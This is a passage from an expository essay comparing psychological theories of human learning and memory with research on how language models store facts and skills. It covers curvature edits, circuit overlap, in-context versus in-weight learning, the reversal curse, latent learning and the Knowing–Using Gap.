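Arithmetic is surprisingly similar to recitation. In one word problem about sheep, the edit damaged the model's addition but not its reasoning. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and set up the same final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of the original's 260.

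Merullo and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which their results cannot distinguish. The model may have memorised the answers to particular sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it rarely uses for other text. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares the first possibility to the way people rely on multiplication tables in mental arithmetic. If the model has memorised answers, an ability that looks like a skill consists partly of stored facts.

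The edit also affected some kinds of fact more than others. The edited model was almost as good as the original at common kinds, such as the largest city in a country, but its accuracy fell by 78% on rarer ones, such as who runs a company. A store reserved for facts would not by itself explain this difference.

However, Merullo and colleagues chose the edit's layers and threshold by searching for settings that suppressed recitation without doing much harm to the rest of the model, so the edit was not a neutral probe. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. They report no edit that damages logic and leaves factual recall intact, so this is at most a single dissociation.

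### Circuits for grammar and for facts

In people, the brain areas that respond to language seem to be distinct from those that support reasoning. In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and colleagues used this finding to distinguish two abilities. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, for example by writing "the keys on the cabinet are" rather than "is". Functional competence means using language to do something, which may require reasoning or knowledge of the world. This distinction overlaps with the one between skills and facts, though the two are not the same. Grammar resembles a skill, since most speakers can use it but few can explain it, and one of the functional tasks, naming a country's capital, requires recalling a fact.

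In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each of ten tasks they found a circuit, a small set of the model's connections that is enough to do the task. To test a circuit on the grammar example, they gave the model "the keys on the cabinet" but replaced the signals outside the circuit with those from "the key on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was enough to choose the correct verb. They accepted a circuit if it preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

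They then compared the circuits in two ways. The first was by overlap, the share of connections in either circuit that belong to both. Overlap was usually low, with a median of 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. The exceptions were closely related functional tasks. Naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27. The formal tasks overlapped little with one another, so by this measure the models had no single region for grammar. If low overlap were enough to show separate systems, most tasks would have their own system. Skill learning and priming raise the same difficulty for the human evidence.

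For the second comparison, Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. A score of 1 means the circuit does the other task as well as the whole model, and 0 means it doesn't help. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between formal and functional tasks. When they sorted the tasks by these scores, all the formal tasks fell into one group, and the two tasks about capitals formed a small separate group.

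This is the best evidence here that different parts of a model do different work, and factual recall does seem somewhat separate from the other tasks. But the scores are low even within groups, and two nearly identical tasks cannot represent factual knowledge in general. Every feed-forward layer also appeared in every circuit, for grammar as well as for capitals, which would be surprising if these layers mainly stored facts.

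### One learning rule and a gradient

The evidence favours a gradient over two separate stores. The gradient runs from things that help a model predict only a few texts, such as a particular passage or an obscure fact, to things that help with a great many, such as following an argument. Training could produce this gradient with a single rule, which is to change the parameters to reduce the error on each text. Thousands of texts would then strengthen a method they all need, while only a handful would strengthen the model's memory of a chief executive's name. This would explain why the edit hurt rare facts more than common ones, and why it damaged arithmetic at least as much as factual recall. It also fits the finding that the same documents influenced the answers to many slope questions.

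The smooth decline from logic to recitation is weaker evidence against separate stores than it looks, because a model with two stores would show much the same pattern if most tasks used both in different proportions. The sheep problem is one such task, and Wang and colleagues likewise treat tests of models as mixtures of retrieval and reasoning. The difference between common and rare facts is stronger evidence, because it appears within one kind of content.

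A single learning rule could still produce specialised parts, and the circuits for grammar suggest that it does to some extent. These models are all far smaller than the best current ones, which may be organised differently.

The gradient suggests that the company that wants its model to admit mistakes might first look at how varied the training texts are, and then at whether they are descriptions or demonstrations. Thousands of very similar chats might leave a narrow habit that the model uses on few other texts, while documents about many different situations might leave something broader. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments tested a disposition like admitting mistakes. But the company could apply the curvature edit to its document-trained and demonstration-trained models and see which still reports the deleted table.

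## Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

Training stores facts and skills in a model's weights, but the model loses what it learns from a prompt when the prompt ends. This in-context learning is also faster than in-weight learning. Psychologists have drawn a similar contrast between two ways people learn. If the resemblance is close, it should help predict how a prompted model will differ from a trained one.

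### Testing rules and forming habits

Psychologists use the label "dual-process" for theories of learning and for theories of reasoning. The best-known dual-process theory of learning is COVIS (Competition between Verbal and Implicit Systems), which Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998 to explain how people learn to sort things into categories.

*A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning* describes COVIS as having two systems. The explicit system tries out simple rules, such as "short lines belong in category A", and keeps the current rule in working memory, the small amount of material a person can hold in mind at once. The procedural system gradually links what the person sees to a response, such as pressing a key. It learns from reward through dopamine, which changes the connections between the cortex and the basal ganglia.

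Experimenters try to separate the two systems with a pair of tasks in which people sort lines that differ in length and angle. In the first task, only length matters. The second uses the same categories, which *Categorization* describes as rotated by 45 degrees, so people have to combine length and angle. Their rule is hard to put into words because it amounts to adding a length to an angle. COVIS therefore predicts that people will mostly use the explicit system for the length task and the procedural system for the rotated one.

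In one test of this prediction, J. David Smith and colleagues gave people feedback only after every six answers. According to COVIS, this delay should harm the procedural system because the brain's traces of the line and the key press fade before the dopamine arrives. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025). Late feedback reduced accuracy on the rotated task from 82% to 71%, but accuracy on the one-feature task hardly changed (85% and 84%).

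However, the rotated task also requires attention to two features instead of one, so it may simply be harder. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky tested a rule that was easy to state but used two features, such as "long and steep", and found that late feedback harmed performance on it as much as on the rotated task. Edmunds and colleagues found the same. But when they used Smith's original pictures of rectangles filled with dots, late feedback did more harm to the rotated task than to the two-feature rule. They concluded that neither COVIS nor a single explicit system easily explains all of these results.

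### Why a brain might need two learning rates

Another theory starts from the damage that fast learning can do. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argued that a network has to learn slowly if it is to pick up general patterns by adjusting its connections. Suppose that an animal keeps a single number w, its estimate of how likely a bird is to fly, and updates it after every bird it sees:

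new w = w + ε(x − w)

Here x is 1 if the bird flies and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is the learning rate. If the estimate w is 0.9 and the next bird is a penguin, a learning rate of 0.5 cuts it to 0.45, while a rate of 0.01 cuts it only to 0.891. The lower rate eventually gives a better estimate because it averages over many birds.

Learning in small steps does badly when a single event matters. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. With a learning rate of 0.01, the animal's estimate of the danger would rise only from 0 to 0.01, and the animal would probably go back.

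A further problem in real networks is that many pieces of knowledge share the same connections. McClelland and colleagues trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, such as robins, salmon and oaks, and then taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent even plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned much more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

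Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. It is far worse in simple networks than in people. In an experiment with lists of word pairs, people who had learned a second list could still recall more than half of the first. A network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

According to McClelland and colleagues, the brain solves the problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus stores a particular event quickly, using distinct patterns of activity even for similar events so that they interfere less with one another. It then replays the event many times, mixed with other memories, to the neocortex (the brain's outer layer), which changes a little each time. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus tends to destroy recent memories and spare old ones.

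Most of the evidence for replay comes from rodents. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places. While the rat rests or sleeps, they fire again in the same order but about 20 times as fast. Rats form lasting memories less well when experimenters disrupt the bursts of activity in which replay happens. Replay also seems to favour rewarding events, which may stop many ordinary experiences from swamping a rare but important one.

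Kumaran and colleagues later changed the theory, because the neocortex sometimes learns quickly. In one experiment, rats spent weeks learning that each of six flavours meant food was at a particular place in an arena. They then learned two new pairs of flavour and place from a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats did not learn new pairs this fast in an unfamiliar arena. The neocortex therefore seems to learn slowly mainly when new information conflicts with what the animal already knows or is unrelated to it.

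In this theory, the slow system holds word meanings and general facts, and McClelland and colleagues suspect that the same principles apply to some kinds of skill. The theory does not divide memory into declarative and procedural, and in this respect it is closer to Henke's scheme, which also groups habits with facts learned over many encounters.

A language model resembles the neocortex in that it learns through many small changes to shared connections. The prompt is more like working memory than the hippocampus, because the hippocampus makes lasting changes to its own connections, while a prompt leaves no trace in the model once it ends. The prompt can hold far more than working memory, however. A model with only a prompt and trained parameters resembles H.M., who could keep a number in mind and improve with practice but could not remember the day before. Developers can give the model a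 searchable store of documents, which is closer to a hippocampus, but nothing replays a conversation into the parameters unless they train on it.

### Whether to group or mix examples

Teachers can block examples, showing every example of one category before starting the next, or interleave them by mixing the categories. Interleaving is often better, but Carvalho and Goldstone (2015) reviewed the research in *What you learn is more than what you see* and found no single factor that explains all the results. The type of category and the delay before the test both seemed to matter.

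Whether interleaving or blocking works better also depends on the learner's strategy. In *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, Little and Nepangue (2025) asked people to learn 16 invented words in four categories. The last letter determined the category, so words ending in "t", such as "quitinoct", were plants and words ending in "k" were tools. The test used words such as "quitinock", which looks like "quitinoct" but has the ending for tools. People told to memorise learned better from interleaved words, measured by how often they went by similarity. People told to look for a rule learned better from blocked words, measured by how often they went by the last letter. The pattern held about 48 hours later.

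The words were the same for everyone, so the best order depended on how people tried to learn them. The instructions had a fairly weak effect on how people tried to learn, though. In the first experiment, the two groups gave similar ratings for how much they had looked for a rule, 4.6 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale.

### One network that learns in both ways

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, asked whether a single network could reproduce such results without two separate systems. They used small transformers and a text version of the line task. Each line had one of eight lengths and one of eight angles, making 64 possible items. The network saw 32 of them with their category labels, 16 from each category, and was tested on the other 32. The category depended either on one feature or, in the rotated version, on both. The examples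 were either blocked or interleaved.

When there is a simple rule, people do better with blocked examples than with interleaved ones, by about 0.47 standard deviations. In the rotated version, they do better with interleaved examples, by about 0.33 standard deviations. A two-system theory explains this easily, because the explicit system benefits from seeing what a group of examples has in common, while the procedural system benefits from variety.

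Russin and colleagues started with untrained networks and trained them directly on the task. These networks could not yet learn from a prompt, so only in-weight learning was possible. They did much better with interleaved examples in both versions of the task. With blocked examples, they learned the first category and then forgot it while learning the second.

They next used metalearning to teach networks to learn in context, training them on many small tasks so that they got better at learning new ones. They trained each network on 12,000 category tasks, with the labelled examples in the prompt, then froze its parameters and gave it new tasks. Finally, they unfroze the parameters so that the network could learn a new task both from the prompt and by changing its weights.

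An earlier version of the study, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, gives the accuracies:

| How the network learned | Task | Tested on | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Simple rule | Studied items | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Weights only | Rotated | Studied items | 50.0% | 97.9% |
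| Prompt only | Simple rule | New items | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| Prompt only | Rotated | New items | 70.9% | 62.8% |
| Prompt and weights | Rotated | Studied items | 61.8% | 100.0% |

A single network therefore showed both human effects. When the rule was simple, the network could work out the answer from the prompt, and blocking helped. In the rotated version, it made many errors, so its weights changed a lot, and blocking caused forgetting.

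When a network can already work out the right answer from the prompt, training has little error left to correct. If the network gives the right answer a probability of p, the training signal that pushes up the answer's score has a size of 1 − p. The signal is 0.01 when the prompt has made the network 99% sure, and 0.5, or 50 times as strong, when the network is only 50% sure. The training program rescales the signals, so the changes in the weights are not exactly proportional to them.

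The network's results match people's less closely than they first appear to. Russin and colleagues measured the blocking advantage on new items before any weight training, and the interleaving advantage on studied items afterward. When the network then trained on interleaved examples of the simple rule, it soon learned in its weights most of what it had failed to learn from the prompt.

### Effects that the training data built in

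The advantage of blocking came from the practice tasks, not from in-context learning itself. All 12,000 practice tasks had a simple rule and blocked examples, so the network had practised the conditions in which it later did best. Russin and colleagues checked this by changing the practice tasks in a second task, where a network had to place coloured animals on a grid. When the practice examples were interleaved, the network learned equally well from either order. When the practice tasks were rotated, the network showed the blocking advantage on the rotated version instead and had trouble with the simple rule.

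How simple a rule is for a network therefore depends on what the network has been trained on. This makes COVIS harder to apply to a language model, because developers may not be able to predict whether a model can pick up a rule from a prompt by considering how easily people can put the rule into words.

By contrast, the forgetting appeared without being built in, even in networks with no practice, because new changes to shared weights overwrite old ones. The training rule also links success in context to small weight changes, whatever the practice tasks are.

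The grid task showed another difference between the two ways of learning. An animal's colour determined its horizontal position and its species determined its vertical position, or the other way round. The learner saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the rest. For example, someone who knows where blue animals go and where alligators go can place a blue alligator without having seen one. Of the 58 people who saw blocked examples, 47 generalised in this way, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw interleaved ones.

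Networks that learned only through their weights memorised the 9 combinations but could not place the other 16. After metalearning, a network placed all 16 correctly from a blocked prompt, but only 23% from an interleaved one. This gap is much larger than in people, and the practice data could have affected its size, so the network does not predict the size of the human effect.

Russin and colleagues also gave the grid task to two language models, which nobody had trained to prefer blocked examples:

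| Model | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 94% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96% | 79% |

The difference for GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant on its own, with only 80 answers in each condition. Russin and colleagues suggest that the models learned to expect related examples together because people tend to write that way. Both models are now very old, and a stronger model might work out the grid from either order.

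A developer can also separately control two kinds of order that go together in people: the order of examples within a prompt and the order in which training texts change the weights. When Russin and colleagues blocked the examples in each prompt but mixed the order of the weight updates, the network generalised well and did not forget. A developer can therefore group similar examples in a prompt and still shuffle the training data.

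### Flexible now or remembered later

If success in context leaves little to learn from, a network that does well with a prompt should remember less without it. Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly hiding some of the prompt's examples while a network trained. The more they hid, the worse the network did at first and the more errors it made. But its weights changed more, and it later did better on the studied items when the prompt contained no examples.

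Something similar happens in people. When they have only a few things to keep in working memory, they learn the right responses very quickly but remember them less well later than people who learned with a heavier load. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity also show weaker error signals when the load is light. Michael Frank, who worked on the research, explains in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) that errors cue the brain to update long-term memory.

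However, people can also store a rule after working it out. Little and Nepangue found signs that some of what people learned by looking for a rule was more resistant to forgetting than what they learned by memorising. The network would lead us to expect the opposite. A likely reason is that a person who discovers a rule can remember it as a fact, using the hippocampus. A model has no similar way to store a rule from its prompt in its weights.

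Another important difference is that people's brains keep changing while they do a task, but most language models have fixed parameters once they are in use, so a mistake in answering a prompt doesn't improve their weights. The trade-off applies only while developers are training a model.

### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories of reasoning are about how a person reaches an answer, regardless of how they learned the knowledge behind it. The best-known version, in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), contrasts a fast, effortless System 1 with a slow, deliberate System 2. In his standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, as anyone who checks will find, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

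These theories don't exactly match theories of learning. Most adults know at once that seven times eight is 56, which makes it a System 1 answer, but they learned it from explicit instruction. So we can't tell from the speed of an answer how the person learned it.

Some psychologists reject the division between two systems. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the theories are vague, that many of the supposed contrasts are matters of degree, and that the evidence does not show separate systems. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that the features of each system do not reliably occur together. Theorists describe System 1 as unconscious, unintentional, efficient and uncontrollable, and System 2 as the opposite. But an experienced driver brakes at a red light intentionally and with almost no effort. Four features with two values each allow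 16 combinations, and the theory is right only if mental processes fall mainly into two of them.

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had accepted part of this criticism in 2013. They preferred to speak of two types of process, and separated each type's defining features from those that often accompany it. In their account, Type 2 processes need working memory and allow people to think about hypothetical situations, while Type 1 processes run by themselves without working memory. Slowness and correctness are typical of Type 2 but don't define it, so a slow answer may still be wrong.

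This reply keeps the distinction but makes it less useful for prediction. If we know only that someone used working memory, we cannot safely infer that they reasoned well or overrode a habit.

### Reasoning models as a form of System 2

Many people now describe reasoning models in Kahneman's terms. A reasoning model looks like System 2 because it writes out a long series of steps before it answers, while an ordinary chatbot looks like System 1 because it answers at once. The comparison has some merit, since the written steps let a model keep intermediate results and use them later, much as a person uses working memory. The steps also greatly improve the model's answers to many hard problems.

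The model produces the steps one token at a time, using the same weights as for a quick answer, but this doesn't rule out a second way of reasoning. Russin and colleagues showed that one set of weights can support two ways of learning with different properties, and one set might also support two ways of reasoning.

A stronger objection comes from how the models learn to reason. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations of reasoning. During training, the model began to write much longer solutions and to go back over its own steps. A model trained this way may write "let me check that" because checking has often led to reward. COVIS describes the procedural system as learning in the same way, with reward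 strengthening whatever response came before it.

So written reasoning can use something like working memory and still be a practised habit. A child doing long division works slowly, step by step on paper, but is following a routine that took months of practice. The routine is also general, since it works for numbers the child has never seen. Calling a model's reasoning a habit therefore doesn't mean it is narrow or poor.

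Whether written reasoning works like System 2 or is a learned habit affects what we should expect in unfamiliar situations. If it worked as people hope System 2 does, a model would use it to notice when its usual response was wrong. If it is a habit practised mostly on mathematics and code, the model may check its sums carefully but never check whether its morning report leaves out a deleted table. Developers could test this by measuring how often the model admits a mistake with written reasoning on and off, using tasks that range from similar to its training to very different. If the habit is narrow, reasoning should help less as the tasks become less familiar.

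### Predicting what survives without the prompt

The most useful part of the analogy is the trade-off between learning from the prompt and learning in the weights. This trade-off requires only a training rule that responds to errors, which language models have, so it doesn't depend on a model having two systems or anything like System 2.

Evidence for it also comes from much larger models than Russin's. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues describe fine-tuning a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction had already made Spanish likely during training, so producing it required less change to the weights.

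Suppose the company adds "point out any mistake you notice" to the prompt of every chat used to train its demonstration-trained model, hoping to teach the behaviour more firmly. The instruction already makes an admission more likely, so the chats leave the model less prediction error to learn from. The model may then admit its mistakes when it has the instruction but not overnight, when it doesn't. The company would probably do better to leave the instruction out of most of the chats, and to mix the chats with its other training data so that later training does not overwrite what the model has learned.

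## Knowledge that can be used in new ways and knowledge tied to its cue

Someone who has read that Plato taught Aristotle can usually say who Aristotle's teacher was, even though the sentence gives the names in the other order. Squire and Wixted consider this flexibility typical of declarative memory. A habit, by contrast, tends to appear only with its cue, the wording or situation in which the person practised it. But amnesic patients have also learned facts that they could use only with the right cue, and language models often have a similar limitation with facts stored in their weights.

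### Facts that patients could use only in familiar wording

Researchers tried to teach H.M. eight rare words, such as "quotidian". According to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, healthy people learned them in about 7 trials, but H.M. had learned none when the researchers gave up after 20. They estimated that he would have needed 335 trials.

Glisky, Schacter and Tulving (1986), in *Learning and retention of computer-related vocabulary in memory-impaired patients*, had more success with a method they called vanishing cues. A computer showed four patients the definition of a word, such as "a list of choices presented by a program", and added letters of the answer until the patient guessed "menu". On the next trial, the computer gave one letter fewer than the patient had needed. After eight sessions, two patients could produce every word from its definition, and the other two could produce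 about 70% of the words taught this way. The patients still remembered most of the words six weeks later. One of them, C.H., insisted throughout the training that he had never worked on a microcomputer.

The patients depended heavily on the cues. They needed about two trials to learn to do without each letter, but more than eight for the first letter, which was removed last. Glisky and colleagues also tested them with reworded definitions. For example, the original definition of "loop" was a repeated portion of a program, and in the new test the patients were asked where to put instructions that a program should carry out repeatedly. With the new wording, the patients produced 44% of the words they had learned, while people without memory problems produced 63% after much less practice.

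The difference was larger when patients had to combine what they knew. Glisky, Schacter and Tulving (1986), in *Computer Learning by Memory-Impaired Patients*, taught four patients to write, edit and save short programs. The patients correctly said they would lock a program when the researchers asked, in the wording of the lessons, how to protect it from accidental erasure. Only one patient gave that answer when the researchers asked how to make sure that a stored program was not changed or deleted.

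The researchers then asked for a program that would display the answers to four simple sums. The patients already knew how to make the computer do a sum and how to write a program, but had never done both together. They all needed almost an hour of prompting. Three of the four people in the comparison group finished in under five minutes.

Glisky and colleagues called the patients' knowledge "hyperspecific", but they didn't think it was entirely procedural, because the patients could put some of it into words when asked the right question. Declarative memory usually lets people both state a fact and use it in new ways, but these patients could often only state it.

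Amnesia does not always make knowledge this rigid. Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire found in 1988 that amnesic patients did as well as healthy people when tested with paraphrases of sentences they had learned, as Butters and colleagues (1993) recount. One of the patients who learned to program also had attention problems, which could have made a long task harder for her.

Habits can be even more rigid. In 2005 Squire and his colleagues reported that E.P., the profoundly amnesic patient who could still categorise dot patterns, and another patient with similar damage had learned over many weeks which object to choose in each of eight pairs. At the start of each session, neither could describe the task or the objects. When the researchers changed the task's format, the patients' performance collapsed.

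Practice can also make healthy people's knowledge easier to use in one direction than in the other. In 1994 the psychologists John Anderson and Jon Fincham had people learn rules that related the days and times of two sporting events. For example, the second event might take place two days after the first, so that "Monday" leads to "Wednesday". People who practised a rule in one direction became faster in that direction than in reverse. Anderson's explanation is that practice builds a direct, one-way link from a condition to a response. Someone who also remembers the rule as a fact can still work backwards from Wednesday, but more slowly.

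### Usable facts despite early amnesia

Developmental amnesia, a rare condition, is evidence that facts learned slowly, without much help from the hippocampus, are not always tied to their cues. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus, one at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. They had severe amnesia for everyday events, yet they went to mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were within the low average to average range.

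Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, describe one such patient, Jon, who usually took a lift from an underground station on his way to their laboratory. One day the lift was broken and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift, and when the researchers asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had no memory of the climb, but he used a general fact he knew about his life to answer a question about that day.

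Jon's general knowledge was slightly better than that of eight university students, but he learned new facts slowly. In one experiment, healthy people could reliably recall new facts after three trials, while Jon recalled only half of them after six. Twelve weeks later, he remembered 33% of the facts from the second learning session, and the healthy people remembered 41%. They had lost most of their early advantage, perhaps because it depended on remembering the session itself.

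There are three possible reasons why Jon's knowledge was so much more useful than that of the patients who learned to program. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself to learn facts without a normal hippocampus. The damage was also incomplete. In a group of 18 patients, the hippocampus was 28–62% smaller than normal. The third reason may be that Jon learned about the world from years of television news and newspapers, which would have given him the same facts in many forms, whereas the programming patients repeated a fixed set of sentences. This last explanation is a guess, but it would matter most for language models because developers can choose how varied the training texts are.

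Even in developmental amnesia, how people learn a fact can affect how they retrieve it. In an unpublished experiment, four patients watched videos and practised with multiple-choice questions. Later they could answer 85% of the same questions without the choices. But they struggled and became upset when the researchers simply asked what they remembered from the videos.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models had trouble using facts in reverse, a problem they called the reversal curse. Models fine-tuned on invented facts of the form "A is B" failed when a question gave B and asked for A. GPT-4, then one of the best models, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

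The way models learn to predict text explains much of this. When a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle", the last word adds this amount to its error:

−log p(Aristotle | Plato taught)

Training therefore makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught". But someone who asks for Aristotle's teacher needs a different probability to be high:

p(Plato | Who taught Aristotle?)

This second probability is not part of the error on the sentence. The error includes a term for the word "Plato", but the model predicts that word before seeing "Aristotle".

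GPT-4's scores are now out of date. Newer models have trained on far more text, which often gives a fact in both orders, and many of them can reason or search the web before answering. Researchers have also shown that models can easily reverse a fact when the sentence stating it is in the prompt. The reversal curse is therefore a problem with how a model uses what is in its weights, not with its ability to work out the reverse of a sentence.

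### Plato and Aristotle in four conditions

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem, which they compare to old experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across in a maze. When experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to where the food or water had been. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas impaired latent learning in some experiments but not in others.

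Lampinen and colleagues predicted that a model would usually fail to show latent learning from its weights alone. They used Plato and Aristotle to separate the abilities involved. Suppose that a model has trained on texts that say Plato taught Aristotle and then ask whom Plato taught:

| Question | Sentence in the prompt? | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Yes | Correct |
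| Who did Plato teach? | No | Correct, because the model has learned the fact |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Yes | Correct, because the model can reverse a sentence it has in front of it |
| Who taught Aristotle? | No | Usually wrong |

The second and third rows show that the model has learned the fact and can reverse facts, which rules out two simple explanations for the failure in the fourth.

The researchers tested the prediction by training small transformers from scratch, using 1,000 invented entities and relations such as "contains". The models saw 20,000 facts in one direction and the reverse of 19,800 (99%) of them. They could recall the facts in the trained direction, and could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. But their accuracy was close to zero on the 200 reversals missing from the training data, so they had not learned to reverse those facts from memory.

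### Reciting a code without being able to use it

A second experiment gives a case like that of Ryle's chess player, who can recite the maxims but cannot apply them. Lampinen and colleagues created 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with other symbols. Some training texts gave a codebook's name and its full definition, others gave a message and its encoded version, and others gave all of these. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message.

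The models could recite the definitions, including the entries for those symbols. They could also encode the symbols correctly when the definition was in the prompt. When it wasn't, they almost always failed, although they could encode new messages made of symbols they had practised with. Similarly, Glisky's patients knew how to do a sum and how to write a program but could not combine the two.

The third experiment was modelled on the one with rats. An agent moved through mazes, each with 20 objects, and could see only the 5-by-5 area of squares around it. During training it had to find 15 of the objects, and it often passed the other 5, but they were never its goal. When it later had to find one of those 5, it did much worse than with the objects it had practised finding. Its score was not near zero, because an agent can sometimes find an object by wandering.

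### Putting the original text back in the prompt

If a model can use a fact when it is in the prompt but not when it is only in the weights, one remedy is to put the original training text in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to episodic memory. They suggest that the hippocampus keeps new learning from damaging old knowledge and also helps people use an old experience for a purpose they did not have at the time.

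To test the idea, the researchers trained new models with three to seven earlier texts or episodes in the prompt. At least one of these contained the information the model needed, and in most tasks the others were random distractors. The models did well on the missing reversals and the untrained symbols. In the mazes, the agent improved significantly but still did much worse than on its practised goals. Adding only irrelevant texts did not help much, so the benefit came from the information itself.

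The models also needed practice at using information within a single text before they could make good use of a text from elsewhere. The original training data included some texts in which one part helped to predict another, such as a fact followed by its reverse. When the researchers removed these texts, accuracy fell to about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks, even though the models still got the relevant texts in the prompt. Similarly, Russin and colleagues' networks had to practise learning from a prompt before they could do it.

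These results are for ideal retrieval, because the researchers chose the relevant text themselves. A real system has to find that text among millions of others, and the question may not contain the words needed to find it. People have this problem too, such as when they can't recall a name until an hour after they needed it.

### The Knowing–Using Gap

The models in these experiments were small and trained only on artificial data. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in ordinary language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on biomedical and academic facts. Before fine-tuning, these models could answer at most 6% of questions about the facts.

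In one example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. Answering it requires chaining, or using the answer to one question to answer another. After training on 1,000 facts, the six models could recall 97–100% of them but answered only 5–18% of the chaining questions correctly. Dai and colleagues call this the Knowing–Using Gap.

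The 7B and 8B models did only slightly better than the smallest ones. Training on the facts for one question at a time helped more, and the models then answered between 30% and 61% of the chaining questions, depending on the model and fine-tuning method. Even then, they usually succeeded several passes through the data after they had memorised the facts.

This delay follows from the training rule. The models trained only on the separate facts, and once a model is nearly certain of the right answer, the training signal almost disappears, as it does when a prompt gives the answer away. The model may still fail every chaining question, but those questions are not in the training data, so they don't add to the error. Some facts become usable for chaining before the signal fades, and the rest stay tied to their cues.

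### Moving a fact between layers

Dai and colleagues wanted to know whether the models lacked the necessary information or had it in the wrong place. Each layer of a model represents a token as a list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer changes. The researchers used self-patching, which copies a representation from one layer to another.

For the question above, they could save the model's representation of "embryo" after layer 27. They would then run the question again, replace the representation of "embryo" after layer 18 with the saved one, and let the model continue. They tried every pair of layers, or 1,296 combinations for a model with 36 layers. The saved representation came from the model itself, so patching gave the model no new information.

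Across all the models and both sets of facts, patching raised accuracy on chaining questions from 5–18% to 18–54%. The researchers also tried two alternatives on three sizes of a model called Qwen-2.5. One was to ask the model to write out its reasoning, and the other was to insert a representation from an unrelated question. The results for biomedical facts were:

| Model | Recall of single facts | Chaining, no help | Written reasoning | Unrelated patch | Self-patching |
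|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The best patches usually moved a representation from an early or late layer to a middle one. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model can recall the fact directly from where it is stored, but that the fact does not reach the middle layers in a form usable for the second step.

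The self-patching scores are an upper limit, because a question counted as correct if any pair of layers gave the right answer. The unrelated patches also had fewer chances to succeed, since the researchers tried each layer once instead of every pair. The table therefore exaggerates the advantage of moving the right information.

Better evidence comes from a change to the training itself. Dai and colleagues added a second term to the error:

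total error = error on the answer + λ × ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

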